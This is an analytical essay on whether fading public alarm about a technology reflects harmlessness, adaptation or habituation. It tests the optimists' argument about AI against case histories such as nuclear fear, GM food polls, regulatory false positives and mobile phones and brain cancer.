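# Why technology panics fade: harmlessness, adaptation or habituation

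## The argument from past alarms and three reasons an alarm might end

New technologies have often frightened people. In the late nineteenth century, critics blamed cheap novels for murders and suicides. Newspapers claimed that bicycles drove their riders insane. In the 1920s they blamed jazz, which the phonograph had brought into ordinary homes, for murder and delinquency. These fears died down, and the technologies became part of everyday life.

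Optimists about artificial intelligence (AI) treat this history as evidence. They usually argue that people feared earlier technologies and the fears died down, so the fear of AI will probably prove mistaken too. Writers still make this argument. In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott, 2026), a commentary that offers history as a guide to a time that feels unprecedented. Two months earlier, *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) compared the claim that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade with older forecasts of doom. One was a British prime minister's warning after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilization.

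People can stop voicing a fear because they have learned that there was nothing to fear, because somebody dealt with the danger, or because they got used to it. The argument from past alarms assumes the first reason when it infers that fears were mistaken from the fact that they died down.

In this report, an *alarm* is any widespread public or expert concern that a technology will cause serious harm, whether or not the concern is justified. An alarm *fades* when the concern people express falls and stays low, whatever happens to the harm itself.

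### The Tech Panic Cycle

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes new rules on data and AI, published a detailed version of the argument in May 2023, some months after ChatGPT appeared. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro (2023) look back at printed books, recorded sound and motion pictures. The old complaints about novels, jazz and bicycles come from their collection. They argue that fear of each new technology follows a predictable curve with four stages, which they call the Tech Panic Cycle.

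1. **Trusting Beginnings.** Only inventors, specialists and a few commentators know the technology, and fear is low. Critics begin to warn of harms, and the public knows too little to judge the warnings. The stage ends at the "point of panic".
2. **Rising Panic.** Politicians repeat the fears in hearings and draft laws, industries that feel threatened join in, and journalists discover that frightening stories attract readers. Fear reaches its peak, the "height of hysteria".
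3. **Deflating Fears.** People use the technology and come to value it. A scandal or a new feature may still set off a "micropanic", but the critics no longer get the same hearing.
4. **Moving On.** Society takes the technology for granted, and the critics turn to the next one.

Castro had already described the same four stages for fears about privacy in *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015), written with Alan McQuinn for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank. The Washington Examiner's *Time to stop panicking about artificial intelligence* later applied the 2015 cycle to AI and assured readers that the frenzy would "inevitably pass". Grady and Castro put generative AI (systems that produce text, images or music on request) in the second stage, before the peak. They advise lawmakers to wait until the fourth stage before passing any law aimed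 directly at it.

The curve tracks fear but not harm. ITIF (2016) looked at a survey of American attitudes to privacy and concluded that acceptance of new technology "simply takes time". That may well be true, but a rise in acceptance does not show whether the technology people have accepted is harmless.

Grady and Castro give two reasons, in a single sentence, why fear falls in the third stage. Past panics fizzled out, they write, because "markets adapted" and because the concerns proved "clearly overblown". These are different explanations, since an overblown concern would have given markets little to adapt to. Near the end of the report, Grady and Castro lean toward adaptation. They write that a fear's failure to come true does not mean there was never a risk, since society and markets often adapted to reduce it.

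Grady and Castro's advice to lawmakers makes sense if the fears were overblown, because waiting then does no harm. It fits less well with adaptation, because some of the people who did the adapting held public office. By their own account, politicians regulated film content heavily at the height of the alarm, and fears about recorded music subsided after a Senate committee hearing, when the musicians' union wound down its ban on recording in return for royalties. A defender can reply that markets usually manage without legislation, and Grady and Castro do accept laws against actual harms. The reply may be right, but supporting it would require evidence of how the danger was reduced in each case, which a curve of fear doesn't provide.

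### One invented technology, three histories

Suppose a company sells a cheap wall panel that heats a room with a chemical cartridge, and five million homes install one within three years. Doctors warn that vapour from the cartridge will give children a chronic cough. Newspapers report the warning, and 60 percent of parents in a national survey say the panels worry them. Ten years later the alarm has faded, and the figure is 8 percent.

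In homes without a panel, 4 in 100 children have a chronic cough, and that rate never changes. What happened in the homes with a panel?

Perhaps nothing did. The rate there was 4 in 100 from the first winter, the company never changed the cartridge, and parents kept heating their rooms with the windows shut. The vapour does not hurt lungs. This is *harmlessness*, meaning that the feared harm would have been slight even if nobody had acted.

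Or perhaps the doctors were right, and the early panels pushed the rate up to 9 in 100. The company then sealed the cartridge, a new building code required a vent, parents learned to air the room, and the rate fell back to 4. This is *adaptation*, where the danger was real and engineering, law, norms or learned skill reduced it.

Or the doctors were right, and nobody did anything that worked. The rate rose to 9 and has stayed there, and parents now think of a winter cough as something children have. This is *habituation*, in which the harm continues but people stop minding it.

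| Explanation | Children with a cough, per 100, at the height of the alarm | Ten years later | Ten years later, had nobody responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Adaptation | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Habituation | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The survey results are identical in all three histories, so the surveys alone cannot distinguish them. Nor can they rule out that a war or an election pushed the panels out of the news, which could happen in any of the three. Counting coughs today would identify habituation but would not separate harmlessness from adaptation, since both leave 4 in 100. Separating those two requires either a count of coughs from before the repairs or good grounds for filling in the last column. No clinic can record that column, because it is a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would have happened had nobody responded to the alarm.

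A single alarm can also involve all three. Suppose the doctors had forecast that 20 children in 100 would cough, but 9 did with the early panels, 6 did after a better cartridge was introduced, and parents put up with the rest. The 11 forecast cases that never occurred count as harmlessness, the 3 that the new cartridge prevented count as adaptation, and the 2 above the ordinary rate are a harm to which people have become habituated. An optimist and a pessimist could each give a true account by leaving out some of the numbers. Even someone with all the numbers could not tell which of the three changes calmed the parents. One fear about a product can also be justified when another is not. A fear that the panels would catch fire might have been groundless from the start, while the fear about coughs was sound.

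### Reference classes, and why the reason matters

Anyone who argues from past alarms to AI is using a *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate the odds for a new one. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, explain the idea with life insurance. An insurer wants to know the probability that a customer, Alice, will die within the next twelve months. Because nobody can observe that probability, the insurer finds past customers who resemble Alice in age, gender, weight and medical conditions, works out what share of them died within a year, and uses that share as its estimate for Alice.

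The difficulty lies in the word "resemble". No other customer is identical to Alice in every way, so the insurer must choose which resemblances count, and different choices produce different death rates for her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that versions of it affect not only the view that probability is a frequency but also the other main interpretations, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief.

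AI belongs to many classes at once. Grady and Castro place it among inventions that made creative work cheaper to produce, and in that class the alarms look foolish in hindsight. Mueller groups it with forecasts of catastrophe, most of them about war. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander brings up tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin, where people worried too little and many came to harm. He argues that anyone who appeals to the record of false alarms must first show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubts that anyone has done so. He also points out that we learn almost nothing from an example if the person offering it went looking for one that fitted, because everybody already knew that at least one past fear had not come true.

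Grady and Castro expect the objection that AI is unlike books and films. Under the heading "This Time Is Not Different", they answer that alarmists always claim their case is special and forget the past. Their example is the technology critic Tristan Harris, who wrongly said that nobody had been upset by the bicycle. This is a fair criticism of Harris, but it shows only that people have wrongly claimed novelty before. To judge whether AI shares the features of film that made the fear of film fade, we first have to know what those features were.

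Even if everyone agreed on the class, a past frequency would carry over to a new case only if whatever produced it were at work there too. Suppose the insurer has found a good group for Alice, all with her heart condition, and few of them died. If nearly all of them took a certain drug that Alice does not take, the low death rate is accurate but is little help in estimating her risk.

If the heating company releases a second panel with a new chemical and doctors raise the alarm again, someone may point out that the last scare passed. How reassuring that is depends on why it passed. If the first panel was harmless, it is somewhat reassuring, because the doctors have misjudged a vapour before and may be doing so again. If people made the first panel safe, the doctors were right, and the second will be safe only if someone does the equivalent of sealing the cartridge and fitting the vent in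 time. Telling everyone to relax makes that less likely. If people merely got used to the first panel, the end of the last scare is evidence only that parents will stop complaining, and their children may go on coughing.

### What the word "panic" assumes

Much of the writing on this subject uses the word "panic", which suggests a verdict before anyone has looked at the evidence. Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to new media or technologies, especially when young people use them. He treats it as a kind of moral panic, a sociological term for an episode in which a society comes to see a group or activity as a threat to its values.

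So far the definition leaves open whether the response is justified. But Thierer then names "threat inflation" as the rhetorical device most crucial to all technopanics. He follows the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall in defining it as an attempt by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. This makes exaggeration part of the meaning of "technopanic", so a list of technopanics will leave out entirely accurate alarms, however many there have been. If a survey of the list finds that every item was overblown, that result follows from the definition.

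Thierer is more open-minded about why panics pass, and he suggests several possible reasons. Technology may change so fast that the conditions for any one panic soon disappear, new fears may crowd out old ones, the media and elites may lose interest, or people may learn to accommodate the change. He leaves the question to future study. Most of these reasons concern attention, which can fade whether or not a danger remains, and none is that people found out the danger was never there.

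A year later, Thierer chose accommodation. In *Muddling Through* (2014), a post on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, he argued that people get through technological upheaval by learning from experience, setting new norms, pushing back against misuse and, for serious harms, sometimes going to law. Most of that is adaptation, but some of it is closer to putting up with things. He wrote that, like most people, he tolerates the intrusions of modern technology because the benefits outweigh them. He also quoted a critic he respected, Sacasas (2014), who had warned in *10 Points of Unsolicited Advice for Tech Writers* that when people acclimate to the changes a technology brings, this "does not prove that the changes were inconsequential or benign". Thierer called the point "undoubtedly true" and added that the two sides might never agree on a standard for judging which changes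 were benign.

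## Why public concern can fall while the danger stays the same

The number of parents who tell a survey that they worry about their heating panels can fall because some have decided the vapour is safe, or because some have stopped thinking about it even though they still believe it is dangerous.

Accounts of past panics often fail to distinguish three quantities. *Attention* is how much people think and talk about a technology. Pollsters measure it with open questions, such as asking people to name the most important problem facing the country, and historians count magazine articles or people at rallies. *Belief* is how dangerous people judge the technology to be when asked directly. *Harm* is the damage it does or is likely to do, which opinion polls can't measure. Grady and Castro's curve combines attention and belief in a single line called fear.

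### How one worry gives way to another

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and compared their habit to an alcoholic's drinking. Hardly anyone worries about radio now. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben asks why such worries keep returning in almost the same form.

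Orben's cycle has four stages. In the first, "panic creation", a technology becomes popular with the young and people connect it to a problem that already worries them, such as teenage violence or depression. In the second, "political outsourcing", politicians take up the worry, which lets them stand up for children against an industry, and ask scientists for an answer. The third is "wheel reinvention", in which researchers start again with each technology because they have no general theory of how media affect people. They first ask whether the technology harms all children alike, and only later which children it harms, with what content and in what circumstances. In the last stage, "no progress; new panic", the research is still too slow to guide policy when another technology becomes popular and attention shifts to it.

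Researchers have asked nearly identical questions about addiction to radio, comic books, television, video games and social media. Orben writes that evidence did not ease society's concerns in any of these cases, and that the concerns moved to the next technology. Important early studies had found that television did not make children more aggressive, but an American task force still named television violence as a major contributor to violent behaviour. As late as 1989, an editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* warned professionals against playing down television's effects merely because the literature lacked straightforward statistical proof.

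This is a historical finding, drawn from reading about five technologies. Orben does not use surveys to track public concern over time, and does not show that any of the five did harm. But if studies did not end the worry about radio, we cannot treat the end of that worry as a research finding that radio was harmless. The fear may have been groundless and still have ended for an unrelated reason.

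Beliefs can also change without evidence. Orben remarks that many parents today would be delighted to find their children listening to radio dramas instead of looking at their phones. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023) reports that personal experience with a technology weakens people's belief that it corrupts the young. People may well learn something true from that experience, but they may also become comfortable with a technology whose harm is slow or hard to see.

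### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs had described a similar pattern in 1972, in the article *Up and Down with Ecology*. He called it the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages. He applied it to Americans' attention to domestic problems in general, using the environment as his example.

| Downs's stage | What happens | Nearest stage in Orben's cycle |
|---|---|---|
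| Pre-problem | The problem exists, and may be at its worst, but only specialists and interest groups notice | None: Orben starts when a technology becomes popular |
| Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm | The public wakes up to the problem and expects a quick solution | Panic creation, then political outsourcing |
| Realizing the costs of significant progress | People learn that a solution would be expensive and that some of them benefit from the problem | Wheel reinvention, though here the obstacle is slow research and not cost |
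| Gradual decline of public interest | People become discouraged or bored, and another issue is just reaching its alarmed discovery | No progress; new panic |
| Post-problem | The issue gets little attention, with occasional revivals, while agencies created earlier carry on | None: the cycle starts again with the next technology |

Downs assumed that the problem was real, while Orben leaves open whether each technology did harm. But in both accounts, people can lose interest even if no one has removed the danger or shown that it was exaggerated.

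Sometimes public concern falls after somebody has removed part of the danger. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested Downs's idea against the record of organizations in American government, and found that their activity peaked with public concern or just after it. So interest may decline after real work on a problem, but the decline does not show how well the work went.

Pollution, Downs's own example, also shows why attention and belief need to be measured separately. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, reviewed a decade of opinion polls and gave special weight to questions that pollsters had repeated over the years. Its *Environment an Enduring Concern* found that Americans now rarely named pollution among the country's biggest problems, but that their support for protecting the environment had held up. Looking only at the "biggest problems" question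 would have wrongly suggested that they had stopped caring.

### Nuclear fear after 1963

American fear of nuclear weapons fell much further than concern about pollution. In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union built hydrogen bombs and tested them in the open air. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, began to appear in wheat and milk in 1959. That year 64 percent of Americans named war, "especially nuclear war", as the nation's most urgent problem. In September 1963 the Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which confined tests to underground sites. By 1965 the share naming war was 16 percent, and the subject soon dropped off the list of most urgent problems.

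The historian Paul Boyer gives these numbers in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), which also cites a 1969 Gallup poll in which 63 percent named Vietnam among the country's two or three most important problems and 2 percent named nuclear war. The 64 percent and the 2 percent aren't directly comparable, because the pollsters asked different questions and the 1959 category included war of any kind. But other evidence also suggests that concern fell. Magazine articles about nuclear weapons became much rarer after 1963. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, drew 25 to its convention in the spring of 1964 and disbanded.

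The United States and the Soviet Union together had about two-thirds more nuclear warheads in 1980 than in 1963. The American stockpile grew from about 28,000 warheads in 1963 to a peak of about 31,000 in 1967, then shrank to about 24,000 by 1980, according to figures the US government later declassified. Outside estimates put the Soviet stockpile at roughly 4,000 in 1963 and 30,000 in 1980. Boyer adds that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it.

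The danger of nuclear war depends on how destructive a war could be and how likely one is, and a count of warheads measures only the first. Boyer accepts that relations between the superpowers improved after 1963, and he grants that the fall in fear therefore had "a certain rational basis". Because the war never came, nobody can settle by counting how much its likelihood changed. The record supports the claim that concern collapsed while the potential damage grew, but the overall danger may have risen or fallen.

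People also feared fallout from the tests. The treaty reduced this real hazard by moving American, British and Soviet explosions underground, which is an example of adaptation. The physicist and arms-control specialist Bernard Feld said in 1975 that the treaty may have been an "ecological blessing" but was an "arms-control disaster".

Why did people stop talking about nuclear war? Boyer considers two popular answers and finds them insufficient. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had argued that the prospect of annihilation is so hard to bear that people numb themselves to it, and others blamed the influence of the Pentagon and its contractors. Both forces were at work in the 1950s as well, when Americans were very worried, so neither can explain the timing. Boyer offers five reasons of his own:

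- Treaties and summit meetings persuaded people that the risk was shrinking.
- Nuclear weapons became less vivid. With the tests underground, television had little to show, and strategists discussed the subject in acronyms.
- Officials promoted nuclear power as a source of cheap energy and medical wonders, and the hopeful picture of the atom offset the frightening one.
- A small group of experts took over nuclear strategy. Their theory of deterrence, which held that each side's weapons would stop the other from attacking, made large arsenals look like a safeguard.
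- The Vietnam War took over the news and the energies of protesters, and the student radicals of the New Left cared more about other causes.

Treaties and deterrence theory changed what people believed about the danger, whether or not the change was justified. Vietnam and the loss of vividness mostly affected how often people thought about it. For example, the archives of SANE, the leading group in the campaign against nuclear testing, show that when its board met in July 1966, disarmament was item nine on a long agenda mostly about Vietnam.

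### Displaced attention and habituation

Public concern can fall because people turn to another subject, without changing their judgement of the technology. This is *displaced attention*. It is easy to confuse with habituation, because in both cases people stop talking about a danger that remains. Raising the subject again should reveal the difference. People whose attention was displaced will still call the danger serious and want something done about it, while habituated people will show little concern.

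In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies and found that Americans' beliefs about nuclear war had changed very little in four decades, while public interest had risen and fallen. In the early 1950s, the average person put the chance of another world war at about even and assumed it would be nuclear. In the early 1980s, people in Pittsburgh estimated a one-in-three chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes, and people in Chicago estimated one in two. Americans did become more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war, with about 40 percent rating their own chances as poor in the 1950s and about 70 percent by the 1980s.

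When interviewers asked, people said nuclear war frightened them, and 77 percent favoured a mutual freeze on nuclear arms. This looks more like displaced attention than habituation. But they seldom thought about the subject and did almost nothing about it, even in the 1980s, when it was back in the news. Fiske compares the average American to a friend with a one-in-three chance of dying of cancer, who says she is afraid if asked and otherwise goes on with her normal life. It is hard to tell whether the friend has got used to the danger or put it out of her mind, and she may not know herself. Fiske's figures on the perceived likelihood of war also come from before and after the quiet years, so they are weak evidence of what people believed in, say, 1970.

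Another test for displacement is whether concern returns when the rival subject goes away. Nuclear protest revived in the late 1970s, and Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* attributes this partly to the end of the Vietnam War, which freed peace groups to return to the issue. But the article also cites contamination from nuclear power plants, which had renewed the old fears, and the resumption of the Cold War, so the revival might have been a response to greater danger.

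Displacement alone doesn't fit the dates either. The student movement against the bomb had already shrunk to almost nothing by the spring of 1964, and the major American escalation in Vietnam came in February 1965. The war ended in April 1975, yet Boyer quotes writers still complaining of public apathy late that year and in 1976. Vietnam probably prolonged public inattention to nuclear weapons, but it cannot have started the decline in concern on its own.

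### Genetically modified food in Europe

European worry about genetically modified (GM) food appears to have fallen sharply in the 2010s. In Eurobarometer, the European Union's programme of opinion surveys, 66 percent of people were worried about it in 2010 and 27 percent in 2019. An article republished by the Genetic Literacy Project, a website friendly to biotechnology, announced that concern had more than halved. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which commissioned the 2019 survey, was more careful, writing in *Europeans on today's food issues* (2019) that people "seem less concerned" than before.

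The care was justified, because the survey question had changed. In 2010 interviewers went through a list of food risks and asked people how worried they were about each, so a person could be worried about all of them. EFSA redesigned the survey for 2019, and interviewers then asked which topics people had heard of and which of those concerned them most. The questionnaire in Eurobarometer's *Food safety in the EU* (2025) allows up to five answers, and Eurobarometer's *Food safety in the EU* (2022) describes its version as similar to the 2019 one. Someone who was fairly worried about GM food but more worried about five other topics would have counted towards the 66 percent in 2010 but not the 27 percent in 2019.

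The other results suggest that this mattered a great deal. GM food came fourth in 2010, so three other topics must have scored at least 66 percent. In 2019 the top topic, residues of antibiotics, hormones and steroids in meat, scored 44 percent. Either Europeans had become calmer about every leading food risk at once, or the new question lowered all the scores. In the 2025 Eurobarometer, the scores for all 15 topics added up to 365 percent, so people chose between three and four topics each on average. The average topic scored about 24 percent and GM ingredients scored 25, which made them an average worry.

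GM food's position in the ranking is a slightly better guide. It fell from fourth in 2010 to eighth in 2019 and ninth in 2025, but it had new competition from topics such as microplastics. When people named their worries about food without seeing a list, 8 percent mentioned GM food in 2010, and 6 percent mentioned GM organisms or biotechnology in 2025. If those figures are comparable, the true fall in attention was small.

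*GMO lobbyists think EU concerns about GMOs have gone away*, by the anti-GM campaign group GMWatch, offers another reason to distrust the headline. European food companies have kept nearly all GM ingredients out of food for people, and the law requires a label on any that remain. Shoppers who think GM food is dangerous can therefore feel safe, because they don't expect to eat any. GMWatch compares them to people who no longer worry about lead in paint but would not want it back. It adds that most GM crops in Europe go into animal feed, and that shoppers don't see the label on the feed when they buy meat or milk. Some may therefore be calm because they underestimate how much GM produce is used in the food supply.

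GMWatch is right that low exposure can hide an unchanged belief, but the timing doesn't fit the fall after 2010. By the group's own account, supermarkets began removing GM ingredients in the late 1990s, so Europeans had been eating very little GM food for about a decade when 66 percent of them said in 2010 that they were worried. The new survey question is a simpler explanation for most of the drop. To learn whether belief changed, a pollster would have to ask in both years how dangerous GM food would be to someone who ate it.

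The more often alarms about harmful technologies also fade, the less a fall in concern helps us choose between harmlessness, adaptation and habituation. A lasting fall is better evidence about politics than about danger, because it usually means that fewer people are pressing for action. Boyer quotes the political scientist Roy Licklider, who observed in 1971 that when people turned from nuclear policy to Vietnam, the American government came under much less public pressure to change its nuclear policies.

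## Harmlessness: what it takes to show that an alarm was false

A fall in concern is weak evidence about danger, so anyone who calls an old alarm false needs evidence about the harm itself. They need to show that the harm people warned of would have been slight even if nobody had taken protective measures, which is hard to show when somebody did take them.

Producers cure bacon with nitrites, which prevent botulism, but in the 1970s scientists found that nitrites react in the body to form nitrosamines, which are known to cause cancer. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* includes the alarm about nitrites. But Hansen and Tickner recount in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the US Department of Agriculture made producers use less nitrite from 1978 and add vitamin C or a similar compound, which hinders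 the reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable nitrosamines. We therefore can't judge how dangerous the earlier bacon was from the record of bacon made after these changes.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner's 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency updates a study of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious danger before scientists have proved it. Critics argue that the principle leads governments to regulate dangers that don't exist. When the agency invited industry representatives to submit examples of this for an earlier volume, it received none it considered suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) therefore searched for some in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

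Their definition of a regulatory false positive has two parts. First, the authorities must have suspected a risk and taken measures against it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Paying for more research doesn't count. Second, later evidence must show with "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. They took that phrase from a scale used in climate science, where it means 67 to 95 percent confidence.

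To find candidates, the researchers searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This produced 88 cases, most of them from a few books. They then checked each case against the conclusions of international bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO). If no international body had reviewed a case, they used the conclusions of national agencies or, failing that, journal articles. When expert panels disagreed, the researchers usually did not call the alarm false.

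The chapter lists all 88 cases with a verdict on each. Adding up the verdicts gives these totals:

| Category | Why a case belongs there | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jury is still out | The evidence of safety is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Genetically modified organisms |
| Real risk | There is evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| Unregulated alarm | No government took measures | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
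| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics looked at one harm and left out others | 7 | Second-hand smoke and breast cancer |
| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one danger could increase another | 6 | Nitrites |
| False positive | The case meets both parts of the definition | 4 | Saccharin |

Swine flu is the best documented of the four false positives. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. One of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, but by December 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, had been reported, and health officials suspended the programme. They had vaccinated about 40 million of 200 million Americans by then, and the epidemic never came.

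The absence of an epidemic would prove little on its own, because the vaccine might have prevented one. But four in five Americans never had the vaccine, and swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. People outside the programme show roughly what would have happened without it.

In 1977 American regulators required a warning label on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. The decisive evidence came later, when researchers found that it did so through a mechanism that appears to be irrelevant in humans. American regulators also resisted food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill insects and bacteria, in the late 1960s, after a review found adverse effects in animals that had eaten irradiated food. In 1981 the WHO reviewed the evidence and concluded that food irradiated at moderate doses was safe to eat. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture planned for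 extra planting because it expected southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease, to ruin much of the harvest again. The blight returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

Swine flu and corn blight are not technologies, so only two of the false alarms the review accepted were about a technology. Both were false but reasonable on the evidence available at the time. Hansen and Tickner point out, for example, that nobody in 1977 could have known that the cancer mechanism in rats would turn out not to matter for people.

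### Why the count is so low

The claim linking coffee to pancreatic cancer is not among the four because no government restricted coffee. Hansen and Tickner excluded the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism for the same reason. A study of 12 children suggested the link in 1998, and several large studies then found no association. Many British parents refused the vaccine, but health agencies kept recommending it.

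The exclusion makes sense for a study of over-regulation, because a government that did nothing cannot have regulated too much. But it removes some of the best evidence about harmlessness. If people hear an alarm about coffee and keep drinking it without any protective measures, researchers can observe its effects directly and don't have to estimate how many cancers a law prevented.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox raised a different objection. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but argued that the criteria for a "real" risk were so weak that risks nobody had demonstrated could meet them. According to Cox, Hansen and colleagues had

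- treated a company's contamination of its own product as a reason to call the risk real;
- treated the lack of a known safe threshold in the same way;
- taken deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions, which are upper limits, as if they were true values;
- counted the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared risks of dioxin were real; and
- read statistical associations, some of them ambiguous, as cause and effect.

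If Cox is right, the review would have found few false alarms even if there had been many. Some of its classifications do look doubtful. It counts benzene in Perrier mineral water as a real risk, for example, although finding a carcinogen in a bottle does not show that there was enough to hurt anyone. But it also counts air pollution, global warming, and second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer, and these do not depend on the weak criteria. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, and they published the whole list partly so that others could try.

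A looser definition of a false positive raises the total. If we drop the requirement that a government acted, the 11 unregulated alarms become candidates, and the count rises from 4 to at most 15. If we also judge each harm separately, a fear that second-hand smoke causes breast cancer can be false even though second-hand smoke causes lung cancer. This adds at most 7 more alarms, those excluded for too narrow a definition, and brings the maximum to 22. The true figure is lower because some of the added alarms were justified. The unregulated alarms include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women, and the narrowly defined ones include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

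So the same list can yield 4 false alarms or as many as 22, even if no one disputes the evidence. Even 22 is only a quarter of the 88 cases. In the other 66, the danger was real, the evidence was unsettled, or reducing the danger would have created another one. Reclassifying some of the real risks, as Cox would, might raise the number of false alarms further. Still, an optimist who takes examples from a published list of health scares should check each one.

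Part of the disagreement is over what "unfounded" means. The American Council on Science and Health counted a scare as unfounded if a very small risk had been exaggerated, while Hansen and colleagues required confidence that there was no risk. The test of harmlessness falls between these standards, because it allows for slight harm but requires someone to show that the harm would have been slight.

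Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with real dangers that governments ignored. Their method cannot support this, because they started with cases that somebody had already called false alarms instead of sampling alarms or regulations in general. They measured how often critics were right when they called an alarm false.

The researcher Edward Lawless's list of public controversies between 1948 and 1971 is a better sample for estimating how often alarms are false, because he did not select for false ones. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University re-examined 31 of these cases a generation later. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in *Resources*, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. The sample is small and omits alarms that never reached the newspapers, but a false alarm rate of about 42 percent suggests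 that it isn't safe to assume alarms usually prove true or usually prove false.

Mazur also found that warnings with unusually heavy publicity were no more or less likely to be valid than others. If this holds more widely, the amount of publicity in a panic doesn't indicate whether the danger is real. But warnings from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution proved true more often than those from government agents or campaign groups.

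Different standards of proof can lead to different verdicts on the same case. In 1959 Americans were alarmed about traces of a weedkiller in cranberries. Resources lists this as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner class it as unresolved.

### Mobile phones and brain cancer

In 2013 Hansen and Tickner also put mobile phones in the "jury is still out" category, for reasons that later research could address. Few studies had followed people who had used a phone for more than ten years, no studies of children were complete, and most research had dealt with older analogue phones. A few small studies had found slightly more brain tumours among long-term users. In 2011 the WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) had classified radiofrequency fields, the kind that phones emit, as "possibly carcinogenic to humans".

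IARC had based its decision largely on two large case-control studies. In such a study, researchers ask people with a tumour, and similar people without one, how much they used a phone in the past. The method's weakness is that it relies on memory, and patients who are looking for a cause may overestimate their calls. In some studies, patients reported more phone use than expected on the side of the head with the tumour, and less than expected on the other side. This is a sign of faulty recall, because the results taken literally would mean that a phone causes tumours on one side of the head and prevents them on the other.

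In 2019, the WHO commissioned a new set of reviews. The one on cancer in humans, *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* (Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, 2024), combined results from 63 articles with participants from 22 countries. Its main results are relative risks. A value of 1 means that phone users get a tumour as often as other people, and 1.5 would mean 50% more often.

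| Tumour and group | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Glioma, users compared with non-users | 1.01 | 0.89 to 1.13 |
| Glioma, ten or more years of use, studies with the lowest risk of bias | 0.95 | 0.85 to 1.05 |
| Acoustic neuroma, users compared with non-users | 1.03 | 0.85 to 1.24 |
| Brain tumours in children, adolescents and young adults | 1.06 | 0.74 to 1.51 |

Glioma is the most common malignant brain tumour, and acoustic neuroma is a benign tumour of the nerve between the ear and the brain. Karipidis and colleagues also found no increase in risk with more hours of calls. They rated the evidence that phones do not cause these tumours as moderate-certainty, normally the highest rating for observational studies under the system they used.

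No study can prove that a risk is exactly zero, but this one limits how large it could be. Glioma affects about 6 in 100,000 people a year in the United States. If the true relative risk for phone users were 1.13, the top of the interval, phones would add fewer than one case a year per 100,000 users. That would matter to the people who fell ill, but it would be far from the epidemic many people feared.

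National cancer records provide a check that does not rely on memory. *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, and the World Health Organization's programme* (Elwood and Karipidis, 2026) describes the trend in New Zealand, where about half the population had a mobile phone by 2000 and nearly everyone did by 2006. Between 1995 and 2020, the rate of glioma among people aged 10 to 69 fell slightly. These figures make a 15 percent increase in risk for all users unlikely, even if tumours take 20 years to appear. They are less informative about the heaviest users. If only a tenth of the population were at risk, the risk for that tenth would have to rise about two and a half times before the national figures could reliably show it.

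Researchers have also begun to collect the missing evidence on children. A study in 14 countries compared 899 young people who had brain tumours with 1,910 who did not and found no increased risk from phones. A smaller Japanese study of people aged 10 to 29 found an odds ratio (which approximates relative risk when a disease is rare) of 0.92, according to ARPANSA's *No evidence of brain tumour from mobile phone use in Japanese children* (2025). But the confidence interval ran from 0.48 to 1.77, so the study could have missed a substantial increase in risk.

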